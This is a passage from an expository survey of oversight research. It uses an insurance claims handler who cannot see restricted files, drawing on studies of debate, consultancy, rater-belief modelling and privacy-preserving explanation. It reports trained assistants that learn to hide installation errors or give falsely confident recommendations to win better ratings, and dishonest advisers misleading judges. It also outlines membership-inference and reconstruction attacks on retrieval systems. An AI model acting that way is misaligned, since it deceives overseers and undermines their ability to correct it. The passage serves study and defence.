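| Checks the name and adds forty pages of justification | 7 | 7 | None |

Leaving out the doubt is deceptive inflation. The handler sees a confident recommendation and rates it higher than the honest one. Writing forty pages is overjustification. She suspects that a short summary means the assistant skipped the check, so the long version reassures her. Everything in it may be true, but she spends an afternoon reading it while the policyholder waits. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

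Their theorem links the two failures. Take a policy $\pi^*$ that is truly optimal but does not look optimal to the rater, and a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that looks optimal but truly is not. If the observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always produce the same view, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is a simple identity:

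$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

The policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has a lower true value and a higher apparent value, so either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall to account for the difference. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result as a loss of true value that a more favourable evaluation error must offset.

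Training on partial views can still work under the theorem, because there is no problem if the best behaviour also looks best. The theorem also applies without any intention to deceive, since the definition concerns only the rater's errors and ratings. It assumes that the rater's choices follow a standard formula, in which she usually prefers the option she believes is better. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

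The gap between $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ closes if the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, a condition Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Still, the result suggests another use for the cleared reader's sample. A handler who learned from it that about 30% of these refusals were wrong could judge the assistant's overall performance fairly well, even without knowing which ones.

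Lang and colleagues also trained simulated software assistants with a simulated rater who saw only a log. One assistant could install a package normally or use a command that suppressed error messages. An empty log might mean the assistant had skipped the installation or had hidden a failure. If the rater underestimated the chance of a hidden failure, the assistant learned to hide errors.

In another simulation, a successful installation left no message by default, and the assistant could add a long log that the rater disliked reading. When the rater thought there was a 10% chance that silence meant success, the assistant learned to produce the log. When she thought the chance was 90%, it learned to skip the installation. Neither belief gave the right result, because training led the assistant to exploit whichever one she held.

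### Modelling what the reviewer believed

One possible remedy is to take the raters' beliefs into account when interpreting their ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video in which the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it. They gave it a good rating, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball could have treated their rating as approval of grasping.

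This requires a good deal of knowledge. Lang and Forré describe four things the developer must supply:

- the features the rater cares about
- how strongly each feature is present in every possible case
- how strongly she believes it is present after seeing each observation
- any limits on what her values could be

The developer can then use her ratings to work out how much she values each feature. Sometimes the ratings fit more than one set of values, and this is the remaining *ambiguity*:

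$$\text{Amb} = \Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

Here $\ker \mathcal{E}$ is the set of changes to her values that would leave all her ratings the same. The set $\mathcal{V}$ restricts these to changes consistent with what the developer already knows about her values, and $\Lambda$ converts each change into its effect on the true value of actual cases. If the only remaining effect is zero, her ratings determine what she wants.

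In an example of how ambiguity arises, a reviewer rates four pieces of code. The numbers in the table make up $\mathcal{E}$ and measure how strongly she believes each feature is present.

| Piece of code | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth piece does contain a security flaw, but she misses it. The column for security flaws is therefore all zeros, and her ratings don't show how she feels about them. A system could conclude that she likes security flaws, and that would be consistent with every rating. Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, with the row $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, in which she does notice the flaw, and this removes the ambiguity. She still misreads the fourth piece, but the developer knows this and can allow for it.

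The handler's ratings have the same gap. If she has never knowingly reviewed a refusal that rested on the wrong person's note, her ratings do not show how much she minds that mistake. A cleared reader could tell her about one such case and ask her to rate it. In principle, that one rating might be enough to fill the gap, if the developer had modelled everything else correctly.

The earlier paper offers some experimental support, but only from simulations. Lang and colleagues compared standard training with training that used the simulated rater's exact beliefs in four situations. Standard training never found the best policy, while training with the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained there too. In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant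 used the suppressing command. The system cannot learn separate values for those two outcomes from the ratings, so it may still learn to hide errors.

A developer would never know a real person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes about what the person values. Lang and Forré relax the requirement further by letting the developer use a substitute model that is flexible enough to represent every combination of values and ratings the true model could produce. If the substitute leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer, but its extra flexibility can add ambiguity that the true model would not have. They suggest building the substitute from large AI models and describe the proposal as preliminary.

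Modelling beliefs this way helps the developer train a better assistant, but it does not help the handler with her current claim, because the refusals still look the same to her. Another approach is to have two models argue opposite sides in front of her, in the hope that one will point out what she cannot see.

### When the assistant can ask for help

The AI might also help by asking the human to review its proposal. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a game in which only the human knows what she values and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound. The AI can go ahead or ask. If it asks, the human can trust the proposal or stop it.

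The paper's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that the shelf bracket is partly broken, which the operator cannot see from the floor. Fetching the item from a sound shelf is worth 430 to her, and fetching it from a broken one costs her 840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value of going ahead is

$$0.70 \times 430 + 0.30 \times (-840) = 49$$

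Because this is positive, she would trust the proposal. If she treats the robot's request as routine, she trusts the proposal even when the robot asks. Asking then loses 100 through delay and achieves nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the load falls. She would step in only if she already thought the chance of a hazard was above $430/1270$, or about 34%.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. A request then tells the operator that the shelf is broken, and she stops the robot whatever she believed beforehand. The robot is still unsure about her values. It gives a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop, and otherwise the delay is wasted. Compared with never asking, the average gain is

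$$0.30 \times (0.50 \times 840 - 100) = 96$$

Asking is worthwhile whenever the robot thinks the chance that she would want to stop is above $100/840$, or about 12%. Tong's "slab" is the range of beliefs in which the robot knows of a harm that asking could prevent, but the operator's scepticism about requests makes asking pointless.

A flag from the insurer's assistant could work the same way without revealing the fraud note. The claims handler can overturn any refusal, flagged or not, but a reliable flag would help her distinguish cases that otherwise look identical. If the assistant flagged ten of the 30 wrong refusals and no right ones, she could raise her total of correct decisions from 70 to 80. If it flagged all 100 refusals, the flags wouldn't help her tell them apart.

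This remedy depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the robot and the operator share the same goal, so the robot gains nothing by keeping quiet. But an assistant trained on the handler's ratings may have learned that a confident recommendation scores better than a flagged one. The second is that the robot knows whether its proposal is hazardous. An assistant that has confused two people with the same surname may have no doubt to report, so flagging would not help in the original case.

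Tong also examines what happens when the same situation repeats and the operator can learn from results. The operator needs roughly $L/\eta$ rounds before she starts to step in, where $L$ is how far her belief has to move, in log odds, and $\eta$ is the average information each result gives her. In the warehouse this is quick, because nine in ten hazardous retrievals end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and safe ones never do. In insurance it could be very slow, because a wrongly refused policyholder may give up, and the handler then sees the same closed file as after a correct refusal. If that always happens, $\eta$ is zero and the handler never learns.

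The robot can also keep asking even though she ignores the first request. If she takes that request into account afterwards, she steps in from the next round on. In that case, continuing to ask is better than never asking, provided the robot is confident enough that she would want to stop. The required confidence is somewhat higher than before because the benefit comes later. Tong does not establish whether continuing to ask is better than letting her learn from accidents.

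### What to infer from silence

The handler in the installation examples had to decide what an empty log meant. A policyholder must similarly decide what it means when an insurer will not show him the evidence against him. Economists have studied this as a disclosure problem, usually with a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who does not.

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that withholding evidence can reveal that it is weak. Suppose the insurer's closed evidence has a strength from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The insurer can show or withhold the evidence but cannot fake it, and wants the policyholder to think it is strong. If the policyholder took silence to mean average evidence, strength 3, an insurer with a 4 or 5 would show its evidence. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an insurer with a 3 would also show its evidence. By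 the same reasoning, so would an insurer with a 2, and the policyholder could conclude that a silent insurer has the weakest possible evidence.

The argument depends on the policyholder knowing that the insurer has evidence and can show it at no cost. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) drops the first condition. Investors in its model do not know whether a company's manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has none. A rule that may forbid disclosure has the same effect. If the rule blocks strong and weak evidence equally often, the policyholder's best estimate of the evidence's strength when the insurer stays silent depends on how likely it is that the rule applied.

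| Chance that a policy forbade disclosure | Evidence a free insurer withholds | Average strength behind silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Only strength 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | Only strength 1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | Strengths 1 and 2 | 2.6 |
| 90% | Strengths 1 and 2 | 2.9 |

For the 50% row, the policy silences half of all insurers, and their evidence averages 3. Another 20% are free to speak but hold evidence of strength 1 or 2, which averages 1.5. Together they give

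$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1.5}{0.7} \approx 2.6$$

An insurer with a 3 would rather show it than let the reviewer assume 2.6, and an insurer with a 2 would rather stay silent, so neither has a reason to change. At 90%, the reviewer learns almost nothing from silence, since he would have guessed an average of 3 anyway.

The four closed items in the water-damage claim therefore call for different inferences. Privacy law prevents the insurer from showing him another customer's file, so its silence about that file is no sign of weakness. The insurer could show him its legal advice, so he might suspect that the advice was unfavourable. But if the insurer never releases legal advice, even when it would help, its silence here is uninformative too. The fraud note is harder to judge, because the insurer can probably widen access to it but may have an investigation to protect.

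The reviewer can draw a better conclusion if each withheld item is labeled with the rule that restricts it and whether the insurer could have lifted that rule. But an insurer that chooses its own labels can call weak evidence private, and the reviewer then has to guess how often that happens. Someone other than the insurer would have to check each label against the file, which a cleared reader could do without telling the reviewer anything about the contents.

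## Experiments with judges and decision-makers who lack the model's information

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge, who cannot settle it alone, picks a winner. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. They wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and did not have workplace limits on access to information in mind. But several research teams imitated the gap in ability by hiding a text from the judge, which put the judge in almost the same position as the claims handler.

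### Judging a story without reading it

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The judge saw the question and both answers but not the story, which averaged about 27,700 characters. Two people who had the story each defended one answer, writing up to 750 characters a turn. Up to 250 of those characters could be *certified quotes*, which appeared in yellow to show the judge that they came word for word from the story. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

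For comparison, judges also worked with a single adviser, an arrangement called *consultancy*. The consultant had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge did not know which. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge had as much to read as in a debate.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A dishonest debater has more trouble hiding a passage, because the opponent also has the story and can quote the passage. The ten-point gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway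 through, so the participants differed slightly between the two conditions.

They also scored how well each judge's confidence matched the truth:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

$p$ is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives the right answer 80% after two extra rounds scores −0.42. One who gives it 5% scores below −4, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized. A judge who says 50% without asking for another round scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. With the penalty for extra rounds included, judges in consultancies therefore did worse on average than if they had said 50% and asked for no extra rounds.

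When GPT-4 was the adviser instead, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The figures for model judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. In one form of the debate, human judges could set a question aside if they were less than 75% sure. They kept 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. This suggests that a handler could decide the clear cases herself and send the rest to a cleared reader.

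Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having a model generate several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The consultant result fits what Lang and colleagues proved about training on a rater's partial view. It also suggests that an insurer that tunes a single assistant until its handlers find the explanations convincing may make those handlers less accurate. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than judges who read a fixed transcript.

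*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) widened the test to nine sets of questions, with models as the judges. Three sets came with an article that the judge could not see. On those three, judges did better with a debate than with a consultant, and all but the weakest also did better with a debate than alone. But every judge did best when it could read the article. If an insurer can lawfully show the handler a file, it should do that instead of arranging a debate about it.

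### An adviser who is usually right

Consultants in most of these experiments are wrong half the time by design, and an insurer would not keep an assistant that bad. The 2023 results allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a better one. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants, so the overall figure of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Suppose judges kept those habits with a more reliable assistant, and that debates stayed 84% accurate. Out of 100 recommendations, the handler would then decide this many correctly:

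| Recommendations that are right | Approve everything | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 74 | 84 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 | 84 |
| 90 | 90 | 85 | 84 |

In the last row, approving every recommendation beats both methods, although it catches none of the ten errors. Debate catches about eight of them but also overturns about 14 good recommendations. If all 100 recommendations are refusals, debate is worthwhile only when refusing an honest customer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as paying a false claim. A handler who knew her assistant's record would probably overturn fewer recommendations than these judges did, so the last row may understate how well both methods would work.

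Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real data when they looked only at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen. On the questions with hidden articles, that answer was right 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate overall with a single adviser than with a debate, but they were much better at noticing the model's wrong choices after a debate. The better method for the handler therefore depends on whether she wants the most correct decisions or the fewest uncorrected model errors.

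### What a quotation gives away

Much of the success with hidden texts came from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues compared debates that contained only quotes, only arguments, or both. Model judges did best with quotes alone and worst with arguments alone, because without quotes a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show verified evidence. Otherwise, they note, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story and the judge couldn't detect it.

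The claims handler is in that position if the access policy forbids quoting the fraud note. One model tells her that the note gives a different date of birth from the claim form, and the other denies it. A verified quotation would settle the disagreement but also disclose a stranger's date of birth. Someone cleared to read the note, a role some courts use, could confirm the mismatch without showing her the line.

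In the experiments, human debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story and human consultancies 5.8%, or roughly 970 and 1,600 characters. But a restricted document can be much shorter than a story. Quoting 970 characters from a 2,000-character fraud note would reveal almost half of it, and debaters would naturally choose the half that mattered most. The debaters could also quote any passage, within a length limit, so the results don't show how accurate the judges would have been if a rule had barred quoting the most revealing lines.

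Files also differ from stories because they can be wrong about the events they describe. A story can't be wrong about its own plot, so a certified quote in these experiments was usually true as well as genuine. A certified quote from a fraud note establishes only that the investigator wrote those words. If he wrote down a false rumour, both models could quote him accurately and the handler still wouldn't know it was false. This kind of debate is better at catching a model that has misread or misapplied a document than at catching errors in the document itself.

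The debaters must also notice the problem. Michael and colleagues report that in 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. If neither model notices that the fraud note belongs to another man's claim, they can argue at length about whether the suspicion is strong enough to justify a refusal, and the handler will never learn of the mix-up.

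### Judges who can see everything but know less

Researchers who care mainly about supervising more capable systems have become dissatisfied with hidden texts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call the hidden text an artificial barrier and a poor substitute for a gap in ability. They are probably right, given their purpose. But the barrier is what matters for studying restricted access, so the newer results need careful interpretation, because their judges can see the whole question and lack only expertise.

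Debate has had less success when nothing is hidden from the judge. On the six sets of questions of this kind that Kenton and colleagues used, model judges did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate can change a belief someone already holds. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technical subjects that most people know little about. One subject was supersonic aircraft, which someone might wrongly believe had never carried passengers. Participants chose the statement they believed, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or dealt with a single consultant, and chose again. The experiment had 507 participants across five versions, and about half of those in each version started with a mistaken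 general belief.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while after a consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished about nine points higher than the consultancy group. Debate corrected some people's beliefs, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence was a useful guide to which judgments to trust. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

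Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed some models to start from a mistaken belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their model judges had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they learned little from the debates. If this is right, a model judging a dispute about a closed file could gain more than they did, as the model judges did in the 2024 experiments with hidden stories. An insurer that wanted to save money by replacing the handler with a small model would still need to test that model first.

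Adding more human judges improved accuracy as long as they voted separately. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy further. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when the researchers forced the judges to agree, because those in the minority often gave way even when they were right. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, although those judges also had different personas, which may have contributed.

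Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them can preserve a shared error. An insurer that asks its assistant three times whether to refuse the claim and gets the same answer each time has learned very little about whether the fraud note is about the right man.

### A critic instead of an opponent

In debates with assigned sides, one model must defend a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped that requirement. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole task and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

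Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are correct.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change after adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
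| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B halved to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening opinion, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. For an insurer, one independent critique would also be much cheaper than a full debate.

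Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. As Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In the insurance case, a critic that could read the fraud note would have an obvious advantage over the handler. But the judges in these experiments could test an objection against the task in front of them. If the critic tells the handler that the note names the wrong man, she can't check the note herself and has to ask somebody else to look.

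Jiang and colleagues go further and remove the contest. Two models that disagree look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and either may then adopt the other's answer. The judge will usually accept an answer they agree on, and otherwise has a narrower question to decide. On expert-level exam questions, judges reached 62.1% accuracy this way, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

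A well-chosen crux could give the handler a question to pass to a cleared reader, such as "Does the fraud note concern this policyholder?", which the reader could answer after only a minute with the file. However, the method assumes that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. They can also converge on a wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap. If both models overlook the wrong name, they will agree to refuse the claim, and the handler will have nothing to investigate.

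The following results show why studies with hidden texts need to be kept separate from studies without them. The questions differed between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Judges | Hidden from the judge | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 78% | 88% |
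| Khan and colleagues | Models | The story | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Nothing | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing | 76.6% | 79.0% |

The best support for debate in the handler's situation therefore comes from experiments from 2023 and 2024 that used questions about stories, each with a single true answer, and let debaters quote freely.

### Checking when nothing is closed

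A judge with full access to information still has to decide to inspect it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how their judges handled a critic's objection. In the successful pairings, judges treated it as a claim and checked it against the task. In the other two, judges had everything they needed to check the objection but often didn't. Their rate of verification fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined in, and they summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

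Human judges can be careless too. Michael and colleagues examined debates in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. These judges were competing for places on a leaderboard and had only about a thousand words to read, so a claims handler with a queue of cases may well be less thorough.

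Khan and colleagues instructed their model judges to trust only quotations that the software had labelled as verified, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. A link beside an assistant's answer could lead to a similar mistake, because the handler may take it as a sign that somebody has checked the source. These experiments didn't measure how often office workers open the documents that an assistant cites, but they do show that giving someone access to evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

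*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people relied too heavily on a model after seeing its explanations, even when it made large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. The paper also describes more encouraging field research, in which teachers typically compared an AI system's output about a student with what they could see and hear in the classroom, and often reinterpreted or ignored its advice as a result. Unlike the handler, whose four documents don't mention the fraud suspicion, the teachers had evidence of their own and could consult it immediately.

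### When the person knows something the model does not

The teachers' situation is the reverse of the handler's, because the teachers had information that the software lacked. Much of the research on people who decide alongside a model concerns this reverse case. Child-protection hotline workers, for instance, hear the caller's account, while the model is given only administrative records. The workers told earlier researchers that they were unsure which information the model had and wanted more help working it out.

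Holstein and colleagues tested whether such help improves decisions. They asked 664 people to predict house prices in an unnamed American town. For each house, participants saw a list of facts and a price estimate from a model that had used only some of those facts. They practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, then made predictions for another 12 without feedback. The researchers varied what they told participants about the gaps in the model's information, and some participants saw reminders of which facts the model lacked as they worked.

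Participants who saw those reminders were more likely to combine the model's estimate with their own judgment, but their predictions were no more accurate. In every condition, people working with the model did better than the model alone. Participants with less experience of house prices became less accurate if they learned only during practice that the model lacked some facts. The specific reminders reduced this loss of accuracy.

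This bears on the fourth test of inspection, knowing what the organisation withheld. A general warning that the assistant used restricted material might lead an inexperienced handler to distrust good recommendations. A notice naming the type of each closed item would give her more specific information. The evidence for this is indirect. The participants could see the facts that the model lacked and adjust their predictions accordingly, whereas a handler who learns that there is a fraud note still doesn't know which way to adjust her judgement.

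### Measuring what a missing item is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, provide a way to calculate how much a person could gain from information that their decisions don't yet reflect. It works in both directions, whether the model or the person knows more. The calculation imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows how the evidence relates to the truth and always makes the best possible use of it. Let $R(V)$ be the average payoff that this decision-maker would get from information $V$. If $D$ stands for the decisions a person already makes, the added value of $V$ is

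$$\text{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

The abbreviation stands for agent-complementary information value. The earlier example of 100 identical-looking refusals, 30 of them wrong, illustrates this value. Here, a right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and we assume that the full fraud note would expose every error.

| Information available | Average payoff | Added value |
|---|---|---|
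| The handler's decisions alone | 0.70 | None |
| With a gist giving the year of birth | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| With the whole fraud note | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The gist provides 80% of the note's value while disclosing one number. An insurer with these results would have good reason to show the handler the gist rather than the whole note or nothing.

An item may have low added value because it is irrelevant or because the person's decisions already reflect it. If the handler also had a vendor's risk score that reflected everything in the fraud note, opening the note would not improve her decisions, even though the suspicion was central to the case. An insurer would therefore need to assess closed items together as well as one at a time.

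To estimate the value from past cases, an analyst trains one statistical model to predict the truth from the handler's decisions alone, and another from those decisions and the closed item. The analyst then works out the best decision under each prediction and compares the average payoffs. The analyst must be cleared to read the closed items, and the insurer must know which past refusals were wrong, which it may never find out.

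The result is an upper limit on what the handler could gain, and real people often fall short of it. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. In their own experiment, people improved more over their unaided decisions when the AI model had more information that those decisions lacked. They improved further when a standard explanation of the model's prediction came with a second one that highlighted the features carrying this extra information.

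An explanation like that would be hard to use with restricted documents. For the water-damage claim, the most useful feature to highlight might be the date of birth in the fraud note, which the handler isn't allowed to see.

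## Technical tests of explaining without disclosing

Suppose the insurer keeps that date of birth hidden and tells the handler only that the assistant relied on a fraud investigation. She still learns that an investigation exists, and so will anyone she tells. An explanation of a decision based on restricted records explains very little unless it reveals something about those records. Engineers can try to limit how much it reveals, or replace part of the explanation with a mathematical proof that the handler can check without reading the file.

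### What an explanation gives away

A *counterfactual* explanation tells people what would have changed the decision, such as "we would have paid if your policy had started a month earlier". This helps people who want to contest a refusal, because it gives them a specific point to dispute. But it can also reveal information about someone else. If an insurer tells a policyholder that it would have paid had nobody at his address ever been under investigation, and he knows he never was, he can infer that a previous tenant was.

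Counterfactuals can also expose the vendor's secret. Suppose the insurer refuses claims with a risk score above a cut-off, which is a whole number from 1 to 100. A person who can ask whether a given score would have passed can find the cut-off with at most seven answers, because each answer halves the remaining range and $2^7 = 128$ is more than 100.

Answers that draw on retrieved documents leak information in similar ways. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as stored material that may support an answer but that the system may not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy allows. The fraud note fits this definition. The survey also counts reconstruction as disclosure, so a system can breach the policy without quoting the protected material.

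*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes *membership inference*, in which an attacker uses a system's responses, including signs of how confident they are, to infer whether its database holds a particular record. For a fraud database, whether a record is there may be all that needs to be kept secret. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker compares the system's output with a document they already suspect is in the database, and others in which the attacker asks questions the system could answer only if it had the document. Some attackers start with no particular record in mind and use each answer to choose the next question, until they have rebuilt as much of the collection as they can.

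Research on defences against such persistent attackers lags behind research on attacks. Of the 135 studies that Xu and colleagues selected, 64 mainly present attacks. In 31 of those, the attacker seeks broad effects across questions or records not fixed in advance. Some of these attacks corrupt answers and others extract secrets. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies and 1 of the 15 evaluation studies concentrate on attacks of this kind. A system that leaks nothing on a fixed list of test questions may therefore still leak to an attacker who adapts the questions.

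Better explanations tend to disclose more. The best evidence of the fraud note's influence would come from removing it and running the assistant again. But if the handler is told that this turned the refusal into a payment, she learns that the note existed and that it was damaging. A vaguer explanation would protect the note better, mainly because it would tell her less.

### Redaction

The simplest protection is *redaction*, which removes or masks parts of a text before someone reads it. Its weakness is that a person can be recognisable without a name. Suppose the insurer blacks out the name in the fraud note but leaves the year of birth, the town and the fact that the man claimed for water damage this year. The insurer has 200,000 customers. One in 60 was born in that year, one in 200 lives in that town and one in 50 made such a claim. If these facts are unrelated, the number of other customers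 who match all three is on average about

$$\frac{200{,}000}{60 \times 200 \times 50} \approx 0.33$$

The description will usually fit only the man himself. Each detail looked harmless alone, and a neighbour could easily know all three.

Redacting the note more heavily, by blacking out the stranger's name and date of birth, protects him but also hides the insurer's mistake from the handler. Those details are the evidence that the note is about someone else. A more useful version would replace each detail with a comparison, such as "surname: same as claim form; date of birth: different", though the handler would then have to trust whoever made the comparison.

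The insurer also has to protect copies of the note that aren't stored as text. Retrieval systems usually store each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that software can search by similarity. Mu and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct the original data from these numbers. If the insurer redacts the note on screen but leaves the search index exposed, an attacker may still be able to recover most of the note.

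### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they already know. It works by adding randomness. Let $M$ be a procedure that takes a collection of records and produces a randomised result. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results $S$,

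$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one person's record can make any result at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. Someone who gave a 50% chance to one of two possible versions of the record could become at most 73% sure of it after seeing the result. Someone who started at 10% could reach about 23%.

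Mu and colleagues include differential privacy among the defences that act on a retrieval system's output. To see what it would cost the handler, take the earlier 100 refusals that look identical to her, of which 30 rest on a note about the wrong person. Software compares each note with the claim form and tells her whether the two match, but it sometimes lies at random. To satisfy the definition, it can tell the truth with probability

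$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

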